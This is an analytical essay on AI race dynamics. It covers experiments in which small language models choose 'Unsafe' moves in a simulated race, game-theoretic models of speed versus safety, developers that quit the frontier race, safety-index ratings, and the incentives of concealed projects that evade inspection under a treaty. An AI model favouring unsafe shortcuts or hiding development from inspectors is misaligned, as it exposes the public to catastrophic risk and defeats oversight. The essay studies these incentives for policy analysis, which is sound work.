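People differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven groups with similar sequences of moves, people appeared in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Pham and colleagues also repeated the original regression on the same human data and got almost identical coefficients, including −0.295 for position. This confirms the original calculation but isn't new evidence for the finding.

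In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues measured how often GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe when they were in the lead, in the middle and in last place. GPT-5-nano's rates were 20, 30 and 33 percent. The leaders' lower rate may not be an effect of position, because Pham and colleagues counted every player tied for first place as a leader. In a race where nobody has yet made an Unsafe move, all the players are leaders, so careful groups bring down the leaders' average even if position has no effect. Comparing the middle with last place avoids this problem, and that difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84, 85 and 87 percent, so its position hardly mattered.

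When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, and GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 percent of the time) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues think this is probably because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, as in the human experiment. The description affected the model's choices much more than position did.

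Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's rate of Unsafe moves was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 percent. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the race. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its answers were correct 97 percent of the time when it had to recall the rules, but only 37 percent when it had to work out the current state of the race and 22 percent when it had to update that state after a move. The seven models in the table may be better at this, but a model can't respond to being behind if it has lost track of who is ahead.

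### A race that a laggard could leave

Neither experiment could show whether a laggard would rather quit than cut corners. To test this, an experimenter would have to let players leave in any round, charge them for staying and pay them for leaving, and should vary the payment for leaving. In *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019) varied the payment for staying out of a contest, and fewer people entered when it was higher.

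Safe and Unsafe moves would also have to pay the same within each round, so that players who had given up would gain nothing by choosing Unsafe. Suppose neither move pays anything until the end, staying costs 4 units a round, and leaving pays 15. The other rules stay the same, except that the experimenter can give one player a head start of any size. After the fifth round, a race that continues will last another five rounds on average, so staying to the end costs about 20. The table shows the prospects of a laggard that chooses Unsafe from then on, if the leader always chooses Safe and setbacks are ignored.

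| Gap in steps | Expected winnings | Expected profit from staying | Payment for leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 52 | 15 | Stay and choose Unsafe |
| 2 | 46 | 26 | 15 | Stay and choose Unsafe |
| 3 | 29 | 9 | 15 | Leave |
| 4 | 19 | −1 | 15 | Leave |

In the original game, a laggard would have reason to choose Unsafe at all four gaps, to win at the smaller ones and to earn the extra pay at the larger ones. In this version, laggards at the larger gaps would reveal that they had given up. If the leader also chose Unsafe, the laggard could never narrow the gap, so it should leave no matter how small the gap is.

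The experimenter should assign the gaps at random, because a gap that players create themselves partly reflects how reckless they are. Kassab and Xie did something close to this by giving some players a head start. Assigning the amount each player has already spent would also help, since Goel and colleagues found that laggards who had bid more in the first stage also bid more in the second.

In at least some versions, losers should face setbacks too, because a real company can cause an accident without being in the lead. In other versions, the setback could fall on a third participant who isn't in the race. Comparing these versions would show whether participants who are behind are more careful when they suffer the setback themselves.

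Another version of the game could have Unsafe moves make progress erratic instead of reliably faster. A laggard playing Unsafe would then have some chance of overtaking a leader that was also moving at full speed. The game would resemble the race that Liu analyzed, where the laggard takes the risky move when it is moderately behind and drops out when it is far behind.

The same experiment could also measure what the leader does after its rival leaves. An Unsafe move would then add to the leader's risk without improving its chance of winning, so a leader interested only in money should switch to Safe. If leaders kept choosing Unsafe out of habit, a laggard's exit would reduce the danger less than expected from the payoffs alone.

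## Mathematical models of AI races

In most mathematical models of AI races, competitors gain speed by sacrificing safety rather than by spending money. A laggard can become more reckless or more careful, but it saves nothing by quitting, so the usual cause of discouragement is absent. Its behavior depends mostly on the options it has, the value of second place, and whose carelessness can cause a disaster.

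### Safety traded for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2013 and published in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner uses its AI, and the chance that this goes well equals the winner's safety level.

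Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − η, where η (enmity) measures how much it minds losing. At η = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Entering the race and developing the AI cost nothing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. A lead of 1 is as much as a team could gain by dropping all its safety work. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to the laggard. Losing is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

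s − Δ ≤ (1 − η)s, which means s ≤ Δ/η.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake. This is Δ/η, where Δ is its lead, or full safety if Δ is larger than η. The laggard chooses 1 − η times the leader's safety level, which equals its payoff from losing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) obtains these formulas as a special case of a more general model.

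With η at 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent, and the laggard's safety is 0.1. At a lead of 0.25, these levels rise to 0.5 and 0.25. At a lead of 0.5, the leader is fully safe and the laggard's safety is 0.5. The laggard is always less careful than the leader, but it becomes more careful as the gap grows, which is a kind of discouragement if we count sacrificed safety as effort. This effect disappears when η is 1, because the laggard then has nothing to lose and chooses no safety at any gap.

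Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger. When capabilities are public, only the closest rival affects the leader's safety, and that rival is likely to be closer when there are more teams. If η is 1 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner's average safety is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Persuading the runner-up to quit would make this race safer, but persuading a team further behind would not.

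More information can also increase the danger. Suppose there are two teams, η is 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to cut corners. If each knows both capabilities, the chance is 42 percent, because teams with similar capabilities cut corners even when both are strong.

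### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck in their model of states developing a dangerous military technology. A score advantage of k multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(mk), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 10, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The table shows what their equations imply at that level of decisiveness when both states know the gap.

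| Gap | Laggard's safety (η = 1) | Leader's safety (η = 1) | Chance of disaster (η = 1) | Laggard's safety (η = 0.5) | Leader's safety (η = 0.5) | Chance of disaster (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 58% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 18% | 0.60 | 1.00 | Under 1% |

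When losing is as bad as a disaster, the laggard becomes more reckless as it falls behind, because speeding up improves a state's odds proportionally more when those odds are poor. When losing is half as good as winning, the laggard becomes more careful, because losing to a careful leader is more attractive. In both cases the total danger falls as the gap widens, mainly because the leader becomes more careful. However, with η at 1 and a gap of 1, the laggard still wins 11 percent of the time, and its victories account for just over half of the remaining danger.

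Two equally capable states choose safety of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1, so they are more careful when the race is less decisive, meaning that luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public reduces the danger unless the race is very decisive, with a decisiveness above about 6 in their main example. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability may cut corners in the hope that the rival is also weak, but it loses this reason to do so if it learns that the rival is far ahead.

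Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved that it had a large lead. This is doubtful, because a country that feared attack would have had reason to build missiles however far behind it was.

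### Waiting and paying

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), model a race in which states can learn more by waiting before they use the technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, they found that a larger gap between leader and laggard raises the danger when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. This is probably because a hostile laggard has to act before the leader does, and the further behind it is, the less it has learned by then. A laggard that minds losing less can let the leader go first. As in the table, whether a large gap makes the laggard more careful depends on how bad losing would be for it.

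Of the models discussed here, Naudé and Dimitri's is closest to standard contest theory. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), they use an all-pay contest in which teams must invest in research to compete for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, while weaker teams will be discouraged from entering at all and will save their money. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and using government purchasing to make the race less dangerous. The tax works partly by discouraging teams, because it makes winning less valuable.

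### Firms that can stop or slow down

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model the race as a decision about when to stop. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop for good at any time and keep earning profits from the technology it already has. Only the firm at the frontier creates a hazard, and only while it is advancing. In one example, a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after about 1.9 units of progress. When both firms compete, the leader stops between 1.9 and 3.5.

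A firm in this model can fall behind only by stopping first, so the model can't show what a firm that started behind would do. Fudenberg and Koh use the word "discouragement" for one result, which is that the lower limit on how far the frontier advances rises and then falls as market shares depend more heavily on technology. They attribute the fall to a laggard having little market share to gain. However, their formula for this limit describes a firm whose rival has made no progress, so the firm with little left to gain is the leader.

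In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed, pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. In their "pacing equilibrium", two equally capable firms that have reached the limit of safety knowledge advance no faster than that knowledge does. A firm that is behind always races, because progress raises its profits, costs nothing and adds no risk of disaster until it draws level with the leader. The leader may pause to let the other firm catch up.

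The laggard in the pacing equilibrium races at every gap only because racing is free. Suppose instead that development has a cost. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Both firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and a firm level with its rival earns 100 a year. The leader pauses, and neither firm advances after the laggard catches up. If racing costs the laggard 40 a year, catching up is worthwhile only if it is less than about four and a half years behind. At a cost of 20 a year, the limit is about nine years.

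The laggard's departure could also make the leader less careful. Suppose that safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can, and that the risk of disaster is 8 percent a year whenever a firm is ahead of that knowledge. If both firms pace themselves, each expects profits worth 400 in total, compared with 357 if both race. The threat that the other would race too can therefore keep each firm from racing. If one firm quits for good, that threat disappears. The remaining firm expects 556 from racing and 500 from pacing itself, so it races.

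In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader with no rival chooses full safety, because speed helps only with winning. Fudenberg and Koh's leader earns more from every advance. Whether a laggard's exit makes the leader safer therefore depends on how much the leader would still gain by hurrying.

Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress and build a lead unnoticed. In the example, the firms can sustain it only if each can see the other's progress within about three and a half years. They could sustain it with any delay if the risk were at least 10 percent a year, but couldn't sustain it at all if the risk were below 5 percent.

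### The prize and the shared danger

Firms may race because they want the prize, or because most of the danger they create falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two motives. In its model, three identical laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on research. Faster research helps a laboratory arrive early, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also leaves less time to build up safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three.

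| Rule | Computing power spent on research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets research for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes most of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed, the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. Averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the uncounted danger can be removed, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest's share would be 44 percent. These figures are illustrative because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest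 so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on research.

The laboratories in Gan's model start level, but the prize formula implies that one that fell behind would be discouraged. If a laboratory has two rivals that are level with each other, arriving a month sooner raises its expected payoff by about 2.5 percent when it is level with them, 2.1 percent when it is a year behind, 1.3 percent at two years and 0.6 percent at three. It would therefore have less reason to hurry as it fell further behind, even though research is free in the model. Any computing power it freed would go to customers or safety work, but Gan leaves customer revenue out of the payoffs.

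*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each spends a larger share on speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of disaster increase. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, but it makes AGI more dangerous once the number of firms passes a critical level.

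Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result for the timing of deployment. Players deploy AGI even when the expected value is negative, because leading is better for them than following. A firm too far behind to arrive first would not have this reason to race.

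The same reasoning applies to a laggard deciding whether to quit. Suppose its chance of winning is worth 5, it would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals create a 30 percent risk of one. If the laggard's own work raises the risk to 31 percent, staying is worth 5 − 31 = −26, while leaving is worth −30. It should stay, although it would prefer that nobody raced. If staying also cost 6 in money, its payoff would be −32, and it should leave. Quitting is less attractive than it looks because the laggard would still face the risk its rivals create, but a high enough cost can still make quitting the better choice.

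### When the missing cost matters

The table compares the models whose assumptions are clearest.

| Model | What a laggard can choose | Does effort cost money? | Does second place pay? | Whose actions cause disaster? | Can a laggard be discouraged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety | No | Yes, unless η is 1 | The winner's | Only from cutting corners |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety | No | Yes, unless η is 1 | The winner's, or both sides' in one version | Only from cutting corners |
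| Naudé and Dimitri | Whether to enter and how much to invest | Yes | Only in one version | The winner's | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop | No | Yes | The frontier firm's | No firm starts behind |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed | No | Yes | The frontier firm's | No |
| Gan | Research share | No | Yes | Any laboratory's | Yes, but all start level |
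| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety | No, resources are fixed | The main reward is for being first | Any firm that develops AGI unsafely | Not from spending |

Most of these models leave out the possibility that a laggard quits, which appears when a cost of staying in the race is added to Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. With decisiveness at 10 and η at 1, a state level with its rival would accept a cost of up to 10 percent of the prize's value to stay in. The limit falls to 4.6 percent for a state 0.25 behind, 2.6 percent for one 0.5 behind, and 1.2 percent for one a full unit behind. If staying costs 3 percent of the prize, the laggard quits at a gap somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5, much as it would in an ordinary contest.

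With η at 0.5, the laggard would rather quit even if staying were free. At a gap of 0.25, its expected payoff is 0.33 if it stays and 0.5 if it quits and the leader knows this, because the leader then becomes fully safe. The original model gives the laggard no way to quit, an omission that Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest adding a cost that might keep some states out, and point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons program.

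High training costs alone don't make it unreasonable to leave costs out of a model, because the decision to stay in the race depends on the cost relative to the prize. Suppose losing is worth nothing and staying in costs $50 billion. If winning is worth $1 trillion, the cost is 5 percent of the prize, and a laggard 0.25 units behind should leave. If winning is worth $10 trillion, the cost is 0.5 percent, and even a laggard one unit behind should stay. A model without costs may therefore describe competitors who believe the prize is enormous, provided they can raise the money.

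Leaving out cost is also more reasonable late in a project, when quitting saves little, although a laboratory could still use its chips for something else, such as serving customers. It is hardest to defend when a laggard is deciding whether to pay for the next, larger generation of chips, because the laggard can still avoid almost all of the cost. In these models it has no reason to quit, whereas in a contest with costs it might have a strong one.

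### Danger at the frontier and danger anywhere

If only the most advanced project can cause a disaster, a laggard is dangerous mainly because it may hurry the leader or overtake it. If any careless project can cause one, a laggard may be dangerous however far behind it is. Suppose the leader has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and each of four laggards independently has a 5 percent chance. The total risk is about 27 percent, falling to 10 percent if all four quit. If only the leader can cause a disaster, the risk is 10 percent whether or not the laggards quit, unless their exit changes the leader's behavior.

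Fudenberg and Koh's assumption in *Racing to Ruin* makes sense if disaster strikes when technology crosses some unknown threshold. In that case, a laggard adds no danger by reaching a level that the leader has already passed safely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge may also have caught up by the time the laggard arrives. But a laggard benefits from this knowledge only if it uses it, and one that skips the leader's precautions could have an accident at a level the leader passed safely.

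Laboratory infections are an example of a danger that doesn't depend on being first. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study of high-security biological laboratories that found about one accidental infection for every 100 full-time years of work. A laboratory repeating somebody else's experiment could have such an accident as easily as one doing new research.

In one version of the model, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, as it might if both sides ran risky tests. Each state then bears the full burden of its own safety work but shares the benefit, so it has less reason to be careful. If both sides contribute equally, η is 0.9 and no state knows its own capability, safety is 45 percent lower than when only the winner's carelessness matters, unless it was already at its maximum. When states know their own capabilities and enmity is less extreme, those with low capabilities choose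 more safety because their own accidents would hurt them even if they lost, and the most reckless states are the moderately strong ones.

In Gan's model, if each laboratory adds its own fixed source of risk, a fourth laboratory slightly reduces the reward for speed because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. Each laboratory may therefore slow down, but in Gan's calibration the total risk still rises because one more laboratory can fail.

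A laggard can also create danger by how it uses AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state could automate these decisions with AI well below the frontier, and it might be more tempted to do so after giving up hope of catching the leader.

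## AI projects far behind the leaders, open and concealed

A real AI developer that falls behind can quit, although most of the mathematical models don't include that option. Since 2024 at least four developers have stopped trying to match the leaders. Others have spent more, looked for customers who don't need the best model, or bought a share in a leader.

### Developers that stopped chasing the leaders

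The American startup Inflection AI released Inflection-2.5 in March 2024 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), rated the model close to GPT-4 on several kinds of task. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier, so Inflection was about a year behind by its own account. Less than two weeks after Inflection-2.5 came out, two of the company's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, left for Microsoft, which also licensed Inflection's models and hired much of its staff. Suleyman said that Inflection's chatbot had more than a million active users but that the company had not found an "effective business model."

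Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced a turn to custom models for business customers. The new chief executive, Sean White, said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that the company would not join a race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips. Inflection had given up on the lead, but it continued its research and was still training models larger than its earlier ones.

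Adept, which was building AI agents for companies, lost its founders to Amazon in June 2024. According to GeekWire, Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising" for its underlying models instead of working on its product.

Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in China in 2023 to build frontier models. In December 2024 the company told the teams that trained its largest models and ran its computing that they would be reassigned. Many of their members went to Alibaba, a major investor in 01.AI. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, Lee says only the technology giants can afford to train very large models. He put 01.AI's 2024 revenue at more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). He gave no figure for how far the company was behind the leaders, and said customers had liked its latest model, Yi-Lightning.

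01.AI had stopped building its own base models altogether by 2026. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* reports that the company now adapts models published by other Chinese developers, has about 240 employees and plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027. The Next Web attributes the change to DeepSeek, whose cheap published models made it hard to justify training new ones. But Lee said in January 2025 that 01.AI had been planning the move for months, so DeepSeek's success that winter probably confirmed the decision more than it caused it.

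Germany's Aleph Alpha stopped competing with the leading AI developers in August 2024. Mark Bergen's *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (2024) reports that the company had announced more than $500 million in funding the previous November, but its main model then went without notable updates. The company turned to software that helps clients use any developer's models. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said having a European language model "doesn't justify the investment." In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere announced a deal with Aleph Alpha that The Decoder describes as a takeover. The German retailer Schwarz Group, a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million in financing, according to Fortune (2026).

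About €300 million of Aleph Alpha's funding was a ten-year research grant from a foundation connected with Schwarz. In theory, a laggard that can commit to staying in a race may drive the leader out. A ten-year grant looks like such a commitment, but at about €30 million a year, this one could fund research without being enough to compete with the leaders.

All four companies cited money, and none blamed the gap alone. They were weaker than the leaders as well as behind them. If each generation of models costs more than the last, a developer with limited funds may have to quit even if the gap doesn't grow. A company with other problems may also find it convenient to blame high costs. People close to Aleph Alpha told Bergen that it made decisions slowly, and its 2023 sales were less than €1 million, compared with the €5.9 million it had projected.

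Other startups in a similar position carried on. TechNode (2025) placed 01.AI among China's top six model developers, alongside Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). MiniMax and Z.ai have since listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot plans to do so at a valuation of $30 billion. Lee's statement that only giants could bear the cost was therefore too strong, though it may have been true of 01.AI.

Although these companies left the race, some of their researchers stayed in it. Adept's founders joined Amazon's team working on artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba took over 01.AI's largest-scale research. At Microsoft, Suleyman formed a "superintelligence" team in November 2025 with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Fortune (2025) reports that the team aims to work at the frontier but expects to take several years to get there. A small laggard that quits may therefore strengthen a larger one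 that takes on its people or research.

### Meta's larger bet

Meta responded to falling behind by spending more. Critics panned its Llama 4 model in April 2025, and within months the company had created a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. It spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared a year after Llama 4. Fortune (2026) judged it competitive with the leading models on Meta's own published tests, though not ahead on every test. An updated version in July still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding measure (Fortune, 2026).

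That month Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year from $125 billion to at least $130 billion. Its shares fell by more than 11 percent in five days, according to Victor Tangermann (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly*. Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms," according to Emma Witman (2026) in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

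Meta's planned spending for one year is about 260 times what Aleph Alpha said it had raised in total. Meta can also use much of what it buys even if its models never take the lead. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the spending was improving every part of the core business and Meta would sell some of the technology to other companies. In the multistage races, a prize for each battle keeps a laggard active, and better advertising or recommendations could serve as such a prize. These other uses also make it hard to know how much of the increase was an attempt to catch up, because Meta might have bought many of the same data centers if Llama 4 had been a success.

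### A protected market, or a share in the winner

Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models for anyone to download, raised €385 million a month after Aleph Alpha announced its funding. By June 2024 investors valued it at $6 billion. It never had the best model overall, but it offers European customers an alternative to American suppliers and builds military applications with the same aim of European sovereignty. Even the state government that used Aleph Alpha's software ran part of the system on a Mistral model.

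The two companies competed with the same leaders in overlapping markets but drew opposite conclusions about whether a European model could be profitable. Their funding may explain part of the difference. Only €110 million of Aleph Alpha's funding was equity, which left it less free to spend on models. It also sold mostly to German customers.

Amazon hired Adept's founders to strengthen its own research, but it also invested in the leaders. It already owned part of Anthropic when it and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon will also sell access to OpenAI's system for managing AI agents, and OpenAI will use Amazon's chips. If OpenAI wins, Amazon will profit both as an investor and as a supplier of computing power.

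An investment like this changes a laggard's incentives as a second prize would if the laggard could collect it after quitting. Amazon has less reason to spend heavily on catching up or to cut corners to win. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, it has lower enmity toward the leader. The effect is probably modest, since Amazon still earns more if customers choose its own models.

### How far behind the followers are

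The best-measured gap is between closed models, which only their developers can run or modify, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

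The gap in cybersecurity seems to be a little larger. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's government institute for AI safety estimated it in August at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October.

Gaps this small would not make a laggard quit in most of the models that include luck. They would in the simplest patent race, but real developers can overtake each other, and each new AI model can earn money even if it isn't the best. Many open-weight developers remain active, but this isn't evidence against discouragement, because they aren't far behind.

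However, the figures compare only released models. The leaders have other models that they have restricted or not released, so their lead may be longer. A developer four months behind also may not be able to do the leader's work four months later. Lee describes large models as "teachers" that pass on their abilities to smaller ones, for instance by generating training data for them. A follower that relies on this teaching would slow down if the leader stopped releasing models.

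### Safety ratings of leaders and laggards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 safety indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Seven outside experts assign the grades. The table shows the averages, on a scale where 4.0 is an A, and the grade for testing models for dangerous abilities and other risks.

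| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
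| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The three developers with the best models also have the three best safety scores, which would happen about once in 84 times if capability and safety were unrelated. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found the same divide among eight of these companies. Much of the divide comes from missing documents. Four of the other six developers have not published a framework, meaning a plan for which risks to test for and what to do about them, and the reviewers found almost nothing to assess in those four companies' risk testing.

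Part of the pattern may reflect differences in disclosure rather than safety. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, and answering it is one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. A company might test its models carefully and publish nothing, although it would have reason to publish good results.

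Laggards might also be less careful for other reasons. Testing and documentation need staff, and a small company has fewer people to spare, but Alibaba and Meta are large and still score far below the leaders. Chinese developers answer to national rules and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary plans, so the institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules. Law can't explain why Mistral comes last, since it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. Leadership may matter more in its case, as the reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most serious risks.

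Changes over time are a better test than rankings, because a company's country and size stay roughly the same from one edition to the next. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta published a more detailed framework while trying to catch up. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Both companies were behind throughout, so being behind can't by itself explain why one improved and the other got worse.

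The leaders have also become less strict about safety. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and the institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have replaced it. Contest models also predict this when cutting corners saves time, because the temptation is then strongest for close competitors.

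The ratings therefore support a correlation between lagging and weak safety practice, but they provide little evidence that lagging causes it. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of position from those of culture, size and law. The institute also mostly chooses companies with highly ranked models, so it doesn't grade developers that quit. Moonshot is missing too.

An AI project that trails the leaders can still do harm. Epoch AI found in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. It did so for six releases, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker who wanted only this ability would not need a better model or care who was leading.

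### Agreements with and without a leader

All the developers above compete openly. If governments agreed to restrict advanced AI, a company or state might keep developing it in secret. An authorized project with a large lead could help discourage the secret one, but only if the agreement allowed a project to hold such a lead.

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe applications, but nobody could advance dangerous capabilities until it was safe to do so. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from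 the premise that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. On that view, an authorized project would be as dangerous as a secret one.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another MIRI text, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a milder option in which states could let research continue for now while preparing to shut it down later. MIRI advises against this because it thinks the danger is already clear and doubts that waiting would make it much clearer in time.

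The leading companies have made vaguer offers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing. They would slow down or pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Nobody has specified what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

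An agreement that halts every AI project loses whatever discouragement a growing lead would provide. Suppose a concealed project is four months behind and advances at a quarter of today's pace. If everyone else stops, it reaches the frontier after 16 months and then takes the lead. If an authorized project instead continues at half of today's pace, it will be eight months ahead by then, twice its original lead. A halt therefore depends more on inspection and penalties. An authorized project makes catching up harder, but its own work adds danger, and it may alarm states that don't control it.

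### What second place is worth in secret

A concealed project should continue if its expected winnings exceed the sum of its costs, the expected penalty and the value of complying. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100, the work costs 10, and complying is worth 5. Inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding the project before it finishes, in which case it wins nothing and pays a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is therefore 10, and the project should continue if its expected winnings are more than 25.

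If second place is worth nothing, an undiscovered project needs at least a 31 percent chance of finishing first to be worthwhile. If second place is worth 40, the project can expect 32 (80 percent of 40) even with no chance of finishing first, so no lead will deter it. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of finishing first needed if second place is worth nothing | Chance needed if second place is worth 40 |
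|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0% |
| The penalty is 100 | 44% | 6% |
| The chance of discovery is 40% | 58% | 31% |
| Complying is worth 20 | 50% | 17% |
| The work costs 5 | 25% | 0% |

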